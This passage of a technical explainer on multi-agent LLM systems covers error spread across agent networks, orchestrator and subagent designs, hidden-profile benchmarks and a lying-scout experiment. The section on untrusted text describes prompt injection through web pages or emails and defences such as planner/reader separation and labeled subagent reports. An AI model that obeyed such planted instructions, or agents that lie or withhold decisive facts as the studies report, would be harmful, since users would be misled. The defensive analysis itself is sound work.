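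More links can also make each agent more accurate, because it reads more opinions. In an example by Niu and colleagues, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If τ is 0.12 and q is 1/3, a false claim dies out as long as agents have fewer than 25 neighbours, so anything from 16 to 24 works. If q is 2/3, the limit drops to 12, and no network meets both requirements. The calculation assumes independent errors. If errors are correlated, each extra neighbour improves accuracy less but exposes the agent to false claims just as much.

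The effect of density disappears if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers. Let b be that amount. With k readers, each link carries b/k, so

R = q · (b/k) · k = q · b.

Adding readers then makes each link weaker, and the number of links no longer affects whether a new error starts to spread.

### Removing links and selecting messages

Several methods try to keep useful messages and remove the rest. According to Niu and colleagues, AgentPrune removes redundant or harmful messages, and G-Designer learns to build a different communication graph for each task. Niu and colleagues also cite a study by Shen and colleagues, who replaced one agent's output with a right or wrong one and measured the effect on the group's decision. In that study, moderately sparse graphs stopped many errors while still passing on useful information.

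The clearest benefit of fewer links between agents is that debate uses fewer tokens. Choi and colleagues found that sparse and full debate had nearly the same accuracy. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents that read two peers were just as accurate as agents that read nine and used less than half as many tokens.

A pruning method could also improve accuracy if it identified misleading messages. *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured each message's effect by comparing a model's answer with and without it. With Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected an answer and 1.2% introduced an error. With Gemma-3-4B, messages lowered accuracy on average.

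They then trained a selector that chooses messages based on how they change the receiving model's internal activity. When models answered freely on 2Wiki, a set of questions that require several facts, the selector beat the best competing method by 11% to 31% with the same token limit. It needs training questions with known answers and access to the model's internals. It also compares every possible combination of messages, so four messages require 16 readings and ten would require 1,024.

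Topology also affects how far a user can trust agreement between agents. Huang and colleagues compared independent agents with debates, chains, stars and trees on five benchmarks. When independent agents solved school mathematics problems, the winning answer was right more often than its share of the vote suggested, because the wrong votes were spread over many answers. When chains answered questions about common misconceptions, the winning answer was right less often than its share suggested. A system that chose a topology for each question using their estimate of reliability was more accurate than any single topology.

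### Does topology determine the outcome?

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, comes to the opposite conclusion from a study of beliefs. He gave eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, claims such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. He measured how each model revised its credence, the probability it assigns to a claim, after reading a peer's credence, for many combinations of the two credences. He used these measurements to build an updating rule for each model, then simulated 10,000 agents over 30 rounds on 27 networks.

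How densely or how well the agents were connected explained practically none of the variation in the group's final average belief. He also tested groups of 12 live agents in fully connected, ring, star and small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long ones). Changing the network shifted the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82.

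This happens because of how models revise their beliefs. In classical theories of consensus, agents average their opinions with those of their neighbours, so the group's final opinion depends on where it started. Language models, however, often moved past the peer's opinion or away from it. An exchange could also shift the average of the two opinions. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this average rose by about 0.10 per exchange for both true and false claims. In any network, such a drift pushes the group towards believing the claim, and for four of the eight models, simulated groups came to believe false claims.

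Dhayalkar also found that the wording of messages mattered more than the links between agents. With the same network and starting beliefs, groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents ended with an average credence of 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged.

This result doesn't contradict the finding that extra links spread errors, because the two studies handled communication differently. Dhayalkar's agents read one neighbour per round in every network, so a denser network changed whom they read but not how much. In the experiment with grok-4.3, every additional link exposed another agent to the false claim. The formula for a fixed amount of communication also predicts that density doesn't affect whether an error starts to spread.

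The two studies also measured different things over different periods. Niu and colleagues counted how many agents a single error reached, mostly after one exchange. Dhayalkar measured the average belief of a population after 30 rounds, long enough for a model's own drift to outweigh the network's effects. He also used smaller models, some of which drifted strongly. A shift of 0.11 could still matter to a system that acts on a claim once credence passes 0.5. The live groups of Mistral-7B agents, for example, finished just below that threshold, at 0.47, on false claims.

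Choi and colleagues' centralized debates scored about 8 points lower than their full debates after two rounds, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of links either. The central agent also rewrote the group's answer in each round, so one model's summary replaced several separate opinions. That change may have caused the lower score.

Whether links between agents help also depends on the task. None of Dhayalkar's agents had evidence that the others lacked, so no network could carry a decisive fact from one to another. In the earlier example of the trip abroad, a link between the agent that found the flight and the one that checked visa rules could have prevented the missing visa.

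## Subagents that work in separate contexts and report back

Subagents under an orchestrator don't read each other's work, so one subagent's mistake or useful discovery reaches the others only if the orchestrator passes it on. In a debate, by contrast, each agent reads several others and decides for itself which to believe.

### One research task from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains how Claude's Research feature splits up a question. One test asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed to find the answer. A lead agent with subagents found it. The system works as follows:

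1. The lead agent reads the question, thinks about an approach and saves its plan outside its context. The software cuts off a context that exceeds 200,000 tokens, and the plan could otherwise disappear.
2. The lead agent writes an assignment for each subagent.
3. Each subagent searches, judges the results and decides what to look for next. Typically three to five subagents work at the same time.
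4. The subagents return their findings.
5. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it starts further subagents.
6. A separate citation agent reads the finished report and the documents, and locates the passages that support the claims.

Information drops out at every boundary:

| Boundary | What crosses | What stays behind | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to assignment | A description of one piece of the task | The rest of the conversation and the other assignments | The lead agent |
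| Sources to subagent | The pages the subagent finds and opens | Everything it does not search for | The subagent and the search tool |
| Subagent to lead agent | The findings | Failed searches, most of the text it read, and its reasoning | The subagent |
| Findings to final report | The claims the lead agent keeps | Findings it considers irrelevant or doubtful | The lead agent |

The agent that decides what to leave out often doesn't know what the receiving agent will need. The lead agent writes the first assignments before any agent has opened a source, and a subagent writes its report without reading the other reports. In the example of the trip abroad, the agent that found the flight had no reason to think a stop in a third country mattered to the other agents.

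In early versions of the system, the lead agent sometimes gave subagents vague assignments. When it wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now wants each assignment to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. The lead agent also used to start as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so its instructions now include rules about effort. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four subagents, and complex research may need more than ten.

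On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens, since Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. The result therefore doesn't show that several contexts are better than one when both use the same number of tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores, and Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. Still, separate contexts let a system keep using tokens beyond the limit of what one context can hold.

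### Summaries and two-way filters

A subagent's report is a summary of its own work, so if the subagent misjudged what was important, the report will too. Explicit instructions about what to keep can reduce the loss. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has such a list for a related case, in which a model summarizes a long conversation and then continues from the summary. The summary should include:

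- problems and how the model handled them
- options it tried or set aside, and why
- decisions and constraints, in exact form
- the current state of the work
- open questions
- details that would be hard to reconstruct, such as names, numbers and links

The model may condense its own reasoning much further, down to its conclusions. Requiring an exact current state fits Serval's counting experiment, where runs went wrong without one. If a report on the dates in 1900 followed this list, it would have to mention the 29-day February, and the orchestrator could then notice the mistake.

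A separate model can also filter what goes into a subagent and what comes out. In *Chain of Mindset* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator calls on four kinds of subagent. One draws diagrams, one reasons through a single narrow question, one explores two to five different approaches in separate model calls, and one writes and runs code. A Context Gate between the orchestrator and the subagents consists of two further model calls. The input gate reads the history so far and the instruction for the next subagent, and extracts the parts of the history needed for that instruction. The output gate reduces everything the subagent produced to a short result.

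The gate is meant to avoid two opposite faults. A subagent that receives the whole history has to find a few useful lines among many useless ones, and a subagent that receives only the instruction may lack the facts it needs. Jiang and colleagues tested the gate by removing it. With Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that reads text and images, the results were:

| Benchmark | Problems | With the gate | Without the gate |
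|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Real-Fermi (rough estimates) | 557 | 43.5% | 44.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 182 | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 69.7% | 64.1% |
| MathVision-Mini (mathematics with diagrams) | 152 | 63.2% | 54.9% |
| MAZE (following a path in a picture) | 200 | 85.5% | 74.5% |
| Average of the six | | 63.3% | 55.0% |

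Removing the gate also increased the number of tokens by 87%. No other single part mattered as much. Without the gate, the system's average score was slightly below the 56.5% that the same model scored by answering the questions directly, so dividing the work among subagents helped only with a filter.

The average overstates the effect somewhat. The 20-point drop on AIME amounts to six problems, but it counts as much as the result on all 557 estimation questions, where the gate made performance slightly worse. If every problem counts equally, the gate's advantage is about 4 points instead of 8. The test also removed both filters at once, so it doesn't show whether the drop came from giving the subagents too much history or the orchestrator too much output.

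Jiang and colleagues describe the purpose of the gate with a ratio, the information density of what a subagent reads:

ρ_in = |H_rel| / |H_t|,

where H_t is the whole history at step t and H_rel is the part that matters for the subtask. If 2,000 tokens out of 20,000 matter, the density is 0.1, and a perfect filter raises it to 1. But a filter that passes on 500 of the relevant tokens and drops the other 1,500 also reaches a density of 1. The ratio penalizes useless text and ignores missing text, which is the more dangerous fault, because a subagent can't see that something is missing.

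The worked example from Jiang and colleagues may contain such a loss. The question is how long the Sun's arms would be if the Sun were the head of a body. The drawing subagent reports that a body is about 7.5 head-heights tall and an arm is about 3.5 times "head size". The orchestrator keeps only the second figure in its notes, without the unit that explained "head size", and asks another subagent whether the phrase means the Sun's radius or its diameter. That subagent chooses the radius, so the system's answer is 3.5 × 696,340 km, or 2,437,190 km. Jiang and colleagues treat the ambiguity as resolved and give the same figure as the correct answer. But the first report gave the body's height in head-heights, and the height of a round head is its diameter, which would double the result.

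### Fixed fields checked by ordinary code

A summary can contain anything, so a stricter control lets only named fields cross, and ordinary code checks them before the next model reads them. A subagent that works out an interval might have to return a start date, an end date, a number of days and a source. A program can reject a reply that has no source, or that has a sentence where a number belongs. Checking the format would still let through the wrong figure of 60 days in 1900, because 60 is a valid whole number. To catch that error, the program has to calculate the interval from a calendar and compare the two figures.

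Code can check a subagent's actions as well as its reports. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, includes an example of a subagent that may read a database but not change it. The subagent has instructions to refuse requests for changes. A script also checks each command before it runs and blocks any that match a list of operations that write data, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

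Such checks depend on how the software handles invalid values. Claude Code reads a subagent's settings from named fields and ignores any field it doesn't recognize, without reporting an error. A developer who misspells the field that limits the number of turns gets a subagent without that limit. If a developer writes a context limit as "200k" instead of 200000, the software reads it as 200, which is below the permitted minimum, and treats the field as absent. By contrast, if none of the tools on a subagent's list exist, Claude Code usually reports the faulty entries instead of starting the subagent.

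Fixed fields leave no place to report an unexpected discovery. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which one subagent checks security and another checks the architecture. If the security subagent finds a flaw in how users log in, the architecture subagent may need that information. A form with fields only for vulnerabilities and their severity would record the flaw but not how it affects the design. A free-text field for anything else would solve this, but it would also let unchecked text through again.

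Code can also decide when subagents start. Course slides from UT Austin recommend keeping this control in code and starting only independent tasks. By their test, a task is ready to hand out once someone can name its output and where that output will merge with the rest.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A web page or an email may contain sentences worded as instructions. A language model reads this text in the same context as its user's request, and it can mistake such a sentence for part of the request. The mistake does the most harm if the same model also chooses what to do next.

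The strictest remedy divides the work between two models. A planner writes the sequence of actions from the user's request alone, and a reader with no tools handles the untrusted text. The reader receives a passage and a narrow question and returns a value, which ordinary code inserts at a placeholder in the plan. In the formula from the first section, the planner's S_i then contains neither the untrusted text nor anything the reader wrote about it.

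Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice if it is under 500 dollars. The planner writes the steps: open the invoice, get the amount, compare it with 500, and pay the supplier's account on file if the amount is lower. The reader returns an amount of 430. Text in the invoice can't add a step to the plan or change the account, but the separation doesn't prevent the invoice from stating a false amount.

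This scheme makes the system less flexible. If the user writes "do what Anna asks in her email", the planner can't list the steps in advance, because they depend on the email's contents. Research is also hard to fit into this scheme, because a lead agent chooses its next searches based on the results of earlier ones.

Claude Code has a looser version. In some sessions, a built-in subagent fetches and reads web pages, and the main agent has no tool for fetching pages itself. But other subagents can still fetch pages, and all of them report in free text, which the main agent reads. Anthropic therefore adds several safeguards to the reports:

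- The software scans each final report for text that imitates its own system messages and alters it so that it reads as ordinary text.
- It puts a warning line above a report that contains such an imitation or mentions certain permission settings.
- A header marks the report as a subagent's output, and adds that any instructions or approvals inside it carry no authority from the user.

The scan doesn't judge whether the content is malicious, and it removes nothing. If a report leads the main agent to attempt an action, that action must still pass the session's permission checks. Anthropic warns that the scan is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can access. This arrangement lets the main agent follow up on what subagents report, but unlike the strict separation, it depends partly on the model heeding a label.

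### The dispute over parallel agents

Developers disagreed in 2025 about whether to use parallel subagents at all. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is the best-known case against them. Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

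Yan thinks that giving both subagents the original request would help, but not enough. A real request usually comes at the end of a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have read files before it decided how to divide the work. Any detail from the conversation or the files can change what an assignment means. He concludes that agents should share the full record of their work, not just single messages.

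Even two subagents that start with the same full record can produce a bird and a background in different styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Each action involves unstated decisions, such as which graphic style to use or how to handle an unusual case. If two subagents must match on ten such decisions and agree on each independently with probability 0.9, they match on all ten in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of cases. Yan therefore recommended a single agent working in sequence. For tasks too long for one context, he proposed that a second model compress the history into its key decisions, though he admits this compression is hard to get right.

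Anthropic published its account of the Research feature a day later. Its strongest argument for subagents comes from tasks like the one about board members, in which the parts hardly depend on each other. If two subagents search in different ways, the lead agent can merge their lists, and if they disagree, it can drop one finding or look again. Two halves of a program based on different assumptions can't simply be merged. Separate contexts also reduce what Anthropic calls path dependency, because an early finding in one search doesn't influence the others.

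The two companies were closer than Yan's title suggests. Both accepted many agents reading in parallel but were wary of letting many agents write. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks contain less parallel work than research does, and that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for tasks that have many dependencies or require all agents to share the same context. Yan accepted Claude Code's subagents at the time because they mostly answered questions and wrote no code.

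*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes arrangements that Cognition has since made work. One is a reviewer that starts with a fresh context and reads only the changes Devin made to the code. It finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that this works best when Devin and the reviewer share no context beforehand, which is the opposite of his 2025 advice. He argues that the reviewer benefits from a short context and can question a bad instruction that Devin followed. Devin then uses the full context, including the user's wishes, to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on.

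The second arrangement is what Yan calls a "smart friend", a strong and expensive model that a cheaper one can consult. The cheaper model still shares its whole context, and it sends a broad question, such as what to do next, because it may not identify which details matter. If the cheaper model hasn't read an important file, the stronger one should instruct it to read the file and consult again, instead of guessing, as it often does by default. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak to recognize when it needed help, but pairing strong models, such as Claude and GPT, improved results on the hardest problems.

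The third is a manager agent that divides a large job among several Devins. Yan says Cognition had to deal with managers that wrote overly detailed assignments without knowing the code well and assumed that other agents knew what they knew, and with agents that failed to pass on discoveries that mattered to the rest of the team. He still advises that only one agent at a time should write, with the others contributing knowledge and judgment, and he dismisses loose swarms of negotiating agents as mostly a distraction. The manager arrangement does not fully fit this advice, since the Devins under a manager carry out pieces of the work themselves. Yan does not compare any of the three arrangements with a single agent, so the evidence for them is a company's experience with its own product.

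Anthropic also covers a wider range of designs now than the lead agent with subagents. In its 2026 guide to coordination, Anthropic describes five:

| Pattern | How information travels | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier | Back and forth between two agents | A verifier without explicit criteria approves everything |
| Orchestrator with subagents | Through the orchestrator | Details disappear when the orchestrator relays them |
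| Agent team | Workers keep their contexts over many assignments and report to a coordinator | Workers make incompatible changes without noticing |
| Message bus | A router delivers messages by topic | A message sent to the wrong agent, or to none, causes no visible error |
| Shared state | All agents read and write a common store | Agents duplicate work or keep reacting to each other |

For most uses, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and changing the pattern when a specific weakness appears. It also recommends dividing work by the context each piece needs rather than by type of work. By that rule, one agent should handle both the bird and the background in Yan's example, because both depend on the same decisions about style and movement.

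Anthropic also warns against too much delegation. *Building Effective AI Agents* suggests giving a single agent additional skills, which are packaged instructions and tools, before moving to several agents. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* notes that this model starts subagents more readily than earlier ones, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. It offers developers an instruction that permits delegation only for large, independent pieces of work and tells the model not to use subagents to check its own work. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 already checks itself, and removing requests for extra verification saves tokens with no loss in quality.

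That seems to conflict with Cognition's reviewer, which keeps finding bugs in finished code, but the two claims rest on different measurements. Yan counts the bugs a reviewer finds but doesn't show how many Devin would have found by rechecking the code in its own context. Anthropic gives no figures for its claim, which concerns one model. In the same guide, Anthropic praises Opus 5 for effective pairs of writers and verifiers when it coordinates a team, so the claim can hardly be a case against verifiers in general.

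Some divisions of labour become outdated as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that this happens because the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model can't do alone. Yan gives an example from 2024, when large models were bad at editing files. Developers had the large model describe a change and a small model carry it out, but the small model often made mistakes when the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, one model usually did both. In the Research feature of 2025, the lead agent had to wait for each group of subagents to finish. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic advises developers to let the lead agent do other work while subagents run, which shortened coding tasks on average at similar quality and cost.

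### What coding products do by default

Claude Code in late 2026 offers both of the arrangements that the dispute was about. An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context. A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the entire conversation, and the main agent can create one without being asked, since this feature is on by default. In Anthropic's documentation, they differ as follows:

| | Ordinary subagent | Fork |
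|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Its own, plus an assignment that the main agent writes | The same as the main agent's, plus its task |
| Conversation so far | Absent | Complete |
| Files the main agent has read | Absent | Present |
| The project's standing instructions | Present, except for the built-in search, planning and web-reading subagents | Present |
| What returns | A final report | A final report |

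Forks address Yan's first objection, that subagents lack the background to understand their assignments. They also cost less than fresh subagents given the same background, because the software can reuse the processing already done on the conversation. They don't address his second objection, because forks running at the same time still can't see each other's choices.

A fork is a poor choice for checking work because it inherits every mistake in the main agent's context. It also reads the work as part of its own earlier turns, and the models Khullar and colleagues tested rated faulty patches too highly under that condition. When an unbiased analysis matters, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends explicitly asking for a subagent that doesn't see the previous discussion.

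Claude Code normally runs subagents in the background while the main agent continues. It allows 20 to run at once and lets them start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. Each layer adds another summary. If every report keeps a given detail with probability 0.8, a detail from the third layer reaches the main agent about half the time (0.8³ is 51%). Claude Code keeps the full record of an ordinary subagent's work on disk, for 30 days by default, and the main agent can usually resume a finished subagent with its history intact. A detail missing from a report can therefore be recovered, but only if someone suspects it is missing.

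OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also run specialized subagents in parallel. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that they help keep test logs, error messages and notes from exploring the code out of the main conversation, where the user sets requirements and makes decisions. This material can bury the requirements and decisions, which OpenAI calls context pollution, and may make the session less reliable. Cognition's Devin goes furthest in building a check into the process. According to Yan, Devin and its reviewer work through several rounds by themselves, so that most bugs are gone before a person opens the proposed change.

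## What is lost when information stays in separate parts

Two subagents may each leave out a detail that matters only in combination with the other's. Neither has a reason to mention its detail, and the orchestrator has no reason to ask. Social psychologists have studied this problem in groups of people since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task. In this task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option. Each member also knows facts that nobody else does, and these favour the right option once the group pools them.

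### Three evacuation routes

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the task for language models. In one example, four agents play the leaders of a village and have to decide where to evacuate. All four know these seven facts:

- A bridge over the river leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies.
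- A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. The school there is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the trails.

North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one private fact:

| Agent | Private fact | How it looks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge is still open |
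| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | No route is obviously affected |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Help is on its way |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Supplies will be late |

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two mean that fire has closed the tunnel. Only the driveway to North Hill remains. If agents 1 and 2 share their facts but agents 3 and 4 do not, the group avoids the bridge and drives towards the fire.

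*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a vote, or any other rule for selecting one of several isolated agents' answers, can't be right more often than coverage, the chance that at least one of the answers is right. To do better, the agents have to exchange information.

### How groups of models and people perform

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own facts.

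Across 15 models, an average of 30.1% of agents chose the right option after group discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The test included only tasks that mislead agents at first, so these figures show how well groups recover from a hidden profile, not how often one occurs in ordinary work.

For comparison, 96 people in groups of four did three of the tasks, with 15 minutes to chat:

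| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1. People have a similar difficulty. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows.

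Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents tended to do worse. After discussion, the share of agents that answered correctly was 51% in groups of three, 32% in groups of four, 18% in groups of five, 28% in groups of six and 2% in groups of seven. The trend is uncertain because the three largest sizes each had only five tasks, which differed from those for smaller groups. But some decline is likely, because a larger group has more private facts to share. If each member independently mentioned its fact with probability 0.8, every fact would be mentioned in 51% of groups of three but only 21% of groups of seven.

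### Getting private facts into the discussion

To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to combine them, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the models could combine the facts once they had them.

The standard instructions made sharing harder by limiting each message to one or two sentences and not mentioning that other agents had different facts. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% with these instructions, 36.7% when the prompt explained that agents had different facts, and 46.7% when it asked them to share everything. Accuracy fell to 13.3% when the number of rounds rose from 15 to 20.

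A short protocol worked much better. In each of two rounds, every agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol doesn't reveal that the agents have different facts. On the same 18 tasks, the results were:

| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured protocol |
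|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the two Gemini models scored 55.0% and 39.4% with ordinary discussion on the full benchmark, far above their starting points here. The structured scores are still higher than those figures.

He and colleagues also found that passing on facts works better than passing on arguments. They tested groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents on HiddenBench and compared them with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of tokens. In one design, members forwarded only their private facts, and in another, the software attached everyone's facts to a shared record. One design reached 96% coverage, compared with 65% for the independent agents, and the other reached 88%, compared with 69%.

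A program can also decide which agent speaks next. Babu and colleagues built a controller that asks the agent that has said least for a new fact, or the agent that disagrees most to explain its view. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 83% with the controller and 26% when agents simply took turns. The comparison is not exact, because the controller probably ran on only 45 of the 65 tasks (its scores are all multiples of 1/45) and it makes extra model calls to compare possible next steps. Of all the controller's actions, bringing in the quietest agent contributed most.

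The main obstacle is sometimes combining information rather than sharing it. In 1,620 experiments, *Silo-Bench* (2026) found that agents exchanged information actively but failed to combine what they had gathered. HiddenBench tasks involve a handful of short facts, which are easy to combine once shared. On more complex tasks, a system can get every fact into one context and still reach the wrong answer.

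### Whether stronger models do better

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a hidden-profile test in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties, one of which was clearly better. A group succeeded if a majority voted for the better option. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time. Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so the weaker groups were close to chance or below it.

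Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicts how well its groups do. They may disagree partly because Anthropic compared models from one company, while Li and colleagues compared four model families.

In two of these families, stronger models also did better on HiddenBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro scored 39.4%, 55.0% and 67.1%. When agents took turns in Babu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 10%, 15%, 27% and 28%. In OpenAI's GPT family, GPT-5 models did not clearly outperform smaller ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, although they were better at solving the tasks when given all the facts.

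The results also come from different generations of models and different scoring rules. HiddenBench tested models from 2025 and counted the share of agents that chose correctly from three or more options. In Anthropic's test, most of the evidence for a trend comes from the large jump to Mythos 5. The test doesn't show whether the jump came from general ability or from training that happened to encourage sharing.

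Other experiments suggest that willingness to share is partly separate from ability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required information from one another. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and all were instructed to maximize the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the possible output, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. When the software answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the work.

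Across eight models, the correlation between capability and output was 0.16, but eight models are too few to rule out a much stronger relationship. Some shortfalls may also have had causes other than a refusal to share. The o3-mini agents answered 95% of requests in ordinary play, yet their output fell to 17% when the software made the requests for them, perhaps because they received more requests than they could handle.

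More reasoning can make groups of models worse at sharing information. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models in discussions where an agent could disclose one private fact per round. Reasoning models mostly disclosed facts that supported their own choice. The older GPT-4o-mini disclosed more of the decisive facts but used them less well. Discussion also improved results more when a reasoning model was run with its reasoning switched off.

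Mansuri and colleagues explain this with a threshold. Let c be the rate at which agents who disagree with the majority hide it, a the rate at which agents who go along with the majority also adopt its answer privately, and γ the net rate at which visible dissent leads to corrections. A small correct minority grows only if (1 − c)γ is greater than c·a, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

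If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.6, the minority loses ground once agents hide more than a quarter of their disagreements. Instructing agents to answer honestly even when everyone else disagreed lowered c and made discussion more useful. However, the model counts only opinions, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. The additional recoveries happened when agents revealed private facts.

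### One lying scout among four

Sharing everything helps only if the reports are true. Anthropic tested the danger of false reports in an experiment where a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts, each of which reports on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody tells the listener that a scout may be unreliable. The scouts' areas overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report.

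Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all reports, and the other ignores a scout once it has contradicted two others, which shows that it is the liar. If the first rule is right in 60% of decisions and the second in 90%, a model that is right in 81% has recovered 70% of the lost accuracy. Newer Claude models recovered more of the lost accuracy than older ones. On the route task, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

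### The trade-off between trust and scepticism

The two tests can look alike to the agent that has to decide, because in both, one report points to a different conclusion from the others. The agent should reject that report in the scout test but let it change its mind in the hidden-profile test. A general instruction to be more sceptical of single reports would help with the liar but lead the agent to dismiss the warning about the dam. Anthropic also says that adjusting a single setting to fix either failure makes the other worse.

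Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, expresses this precisely. Let H be the share of correct reports that an agent accepts and F the share of false ones. Its ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A more sceptical agent has a higher threshold for accepting anything, which lowers both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. With invented values, the effect is:

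| Agent | Correct reports accepted | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting, d′ = 1 | 93% | 69% |
| Neutral, d′ = 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Sceptical, d′ = 1 | 31% | 7% |
| Neutral, d′ = 3 | 93% | 7% |

Only a higher d′ improves both columns. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured d′ in seven models, using simulated users who pushed for right or wrong answers. The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9.

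They then instructed three of the models to change an answer only in response to an argument or fact that held up on re-examination. When users claimed authority, this reduced the share of wrong corrections that Llama 3.3 70B accepted from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced the share of right corrections it accepted from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna became less likely to accept either kind and no better at telling them apart. The pressure came from users, so reports from other agents might have a different effect.

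The right amount of scepticism also depends on the model. Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks but lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already been sharing information well, from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Controls that can tell the difference

The lying scout's report contradicts other scouts' observations of the same place, while the warning about the dam conflicts only with the group's preference for West City. An orchestrator can therefore reject reports that conflict with evidence and keep those that conflict only with the current conclusion.

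This test requires some sub-reasoners to examine the same source without reading each other's reports. If only one agent can see the dam, no other agent's report can reveal a lie about it. The test also fails when several agents make the same mistake. Two scouts with the same wrong map could get an honest scout excluded under the rule that removes a scout after two contradictions.

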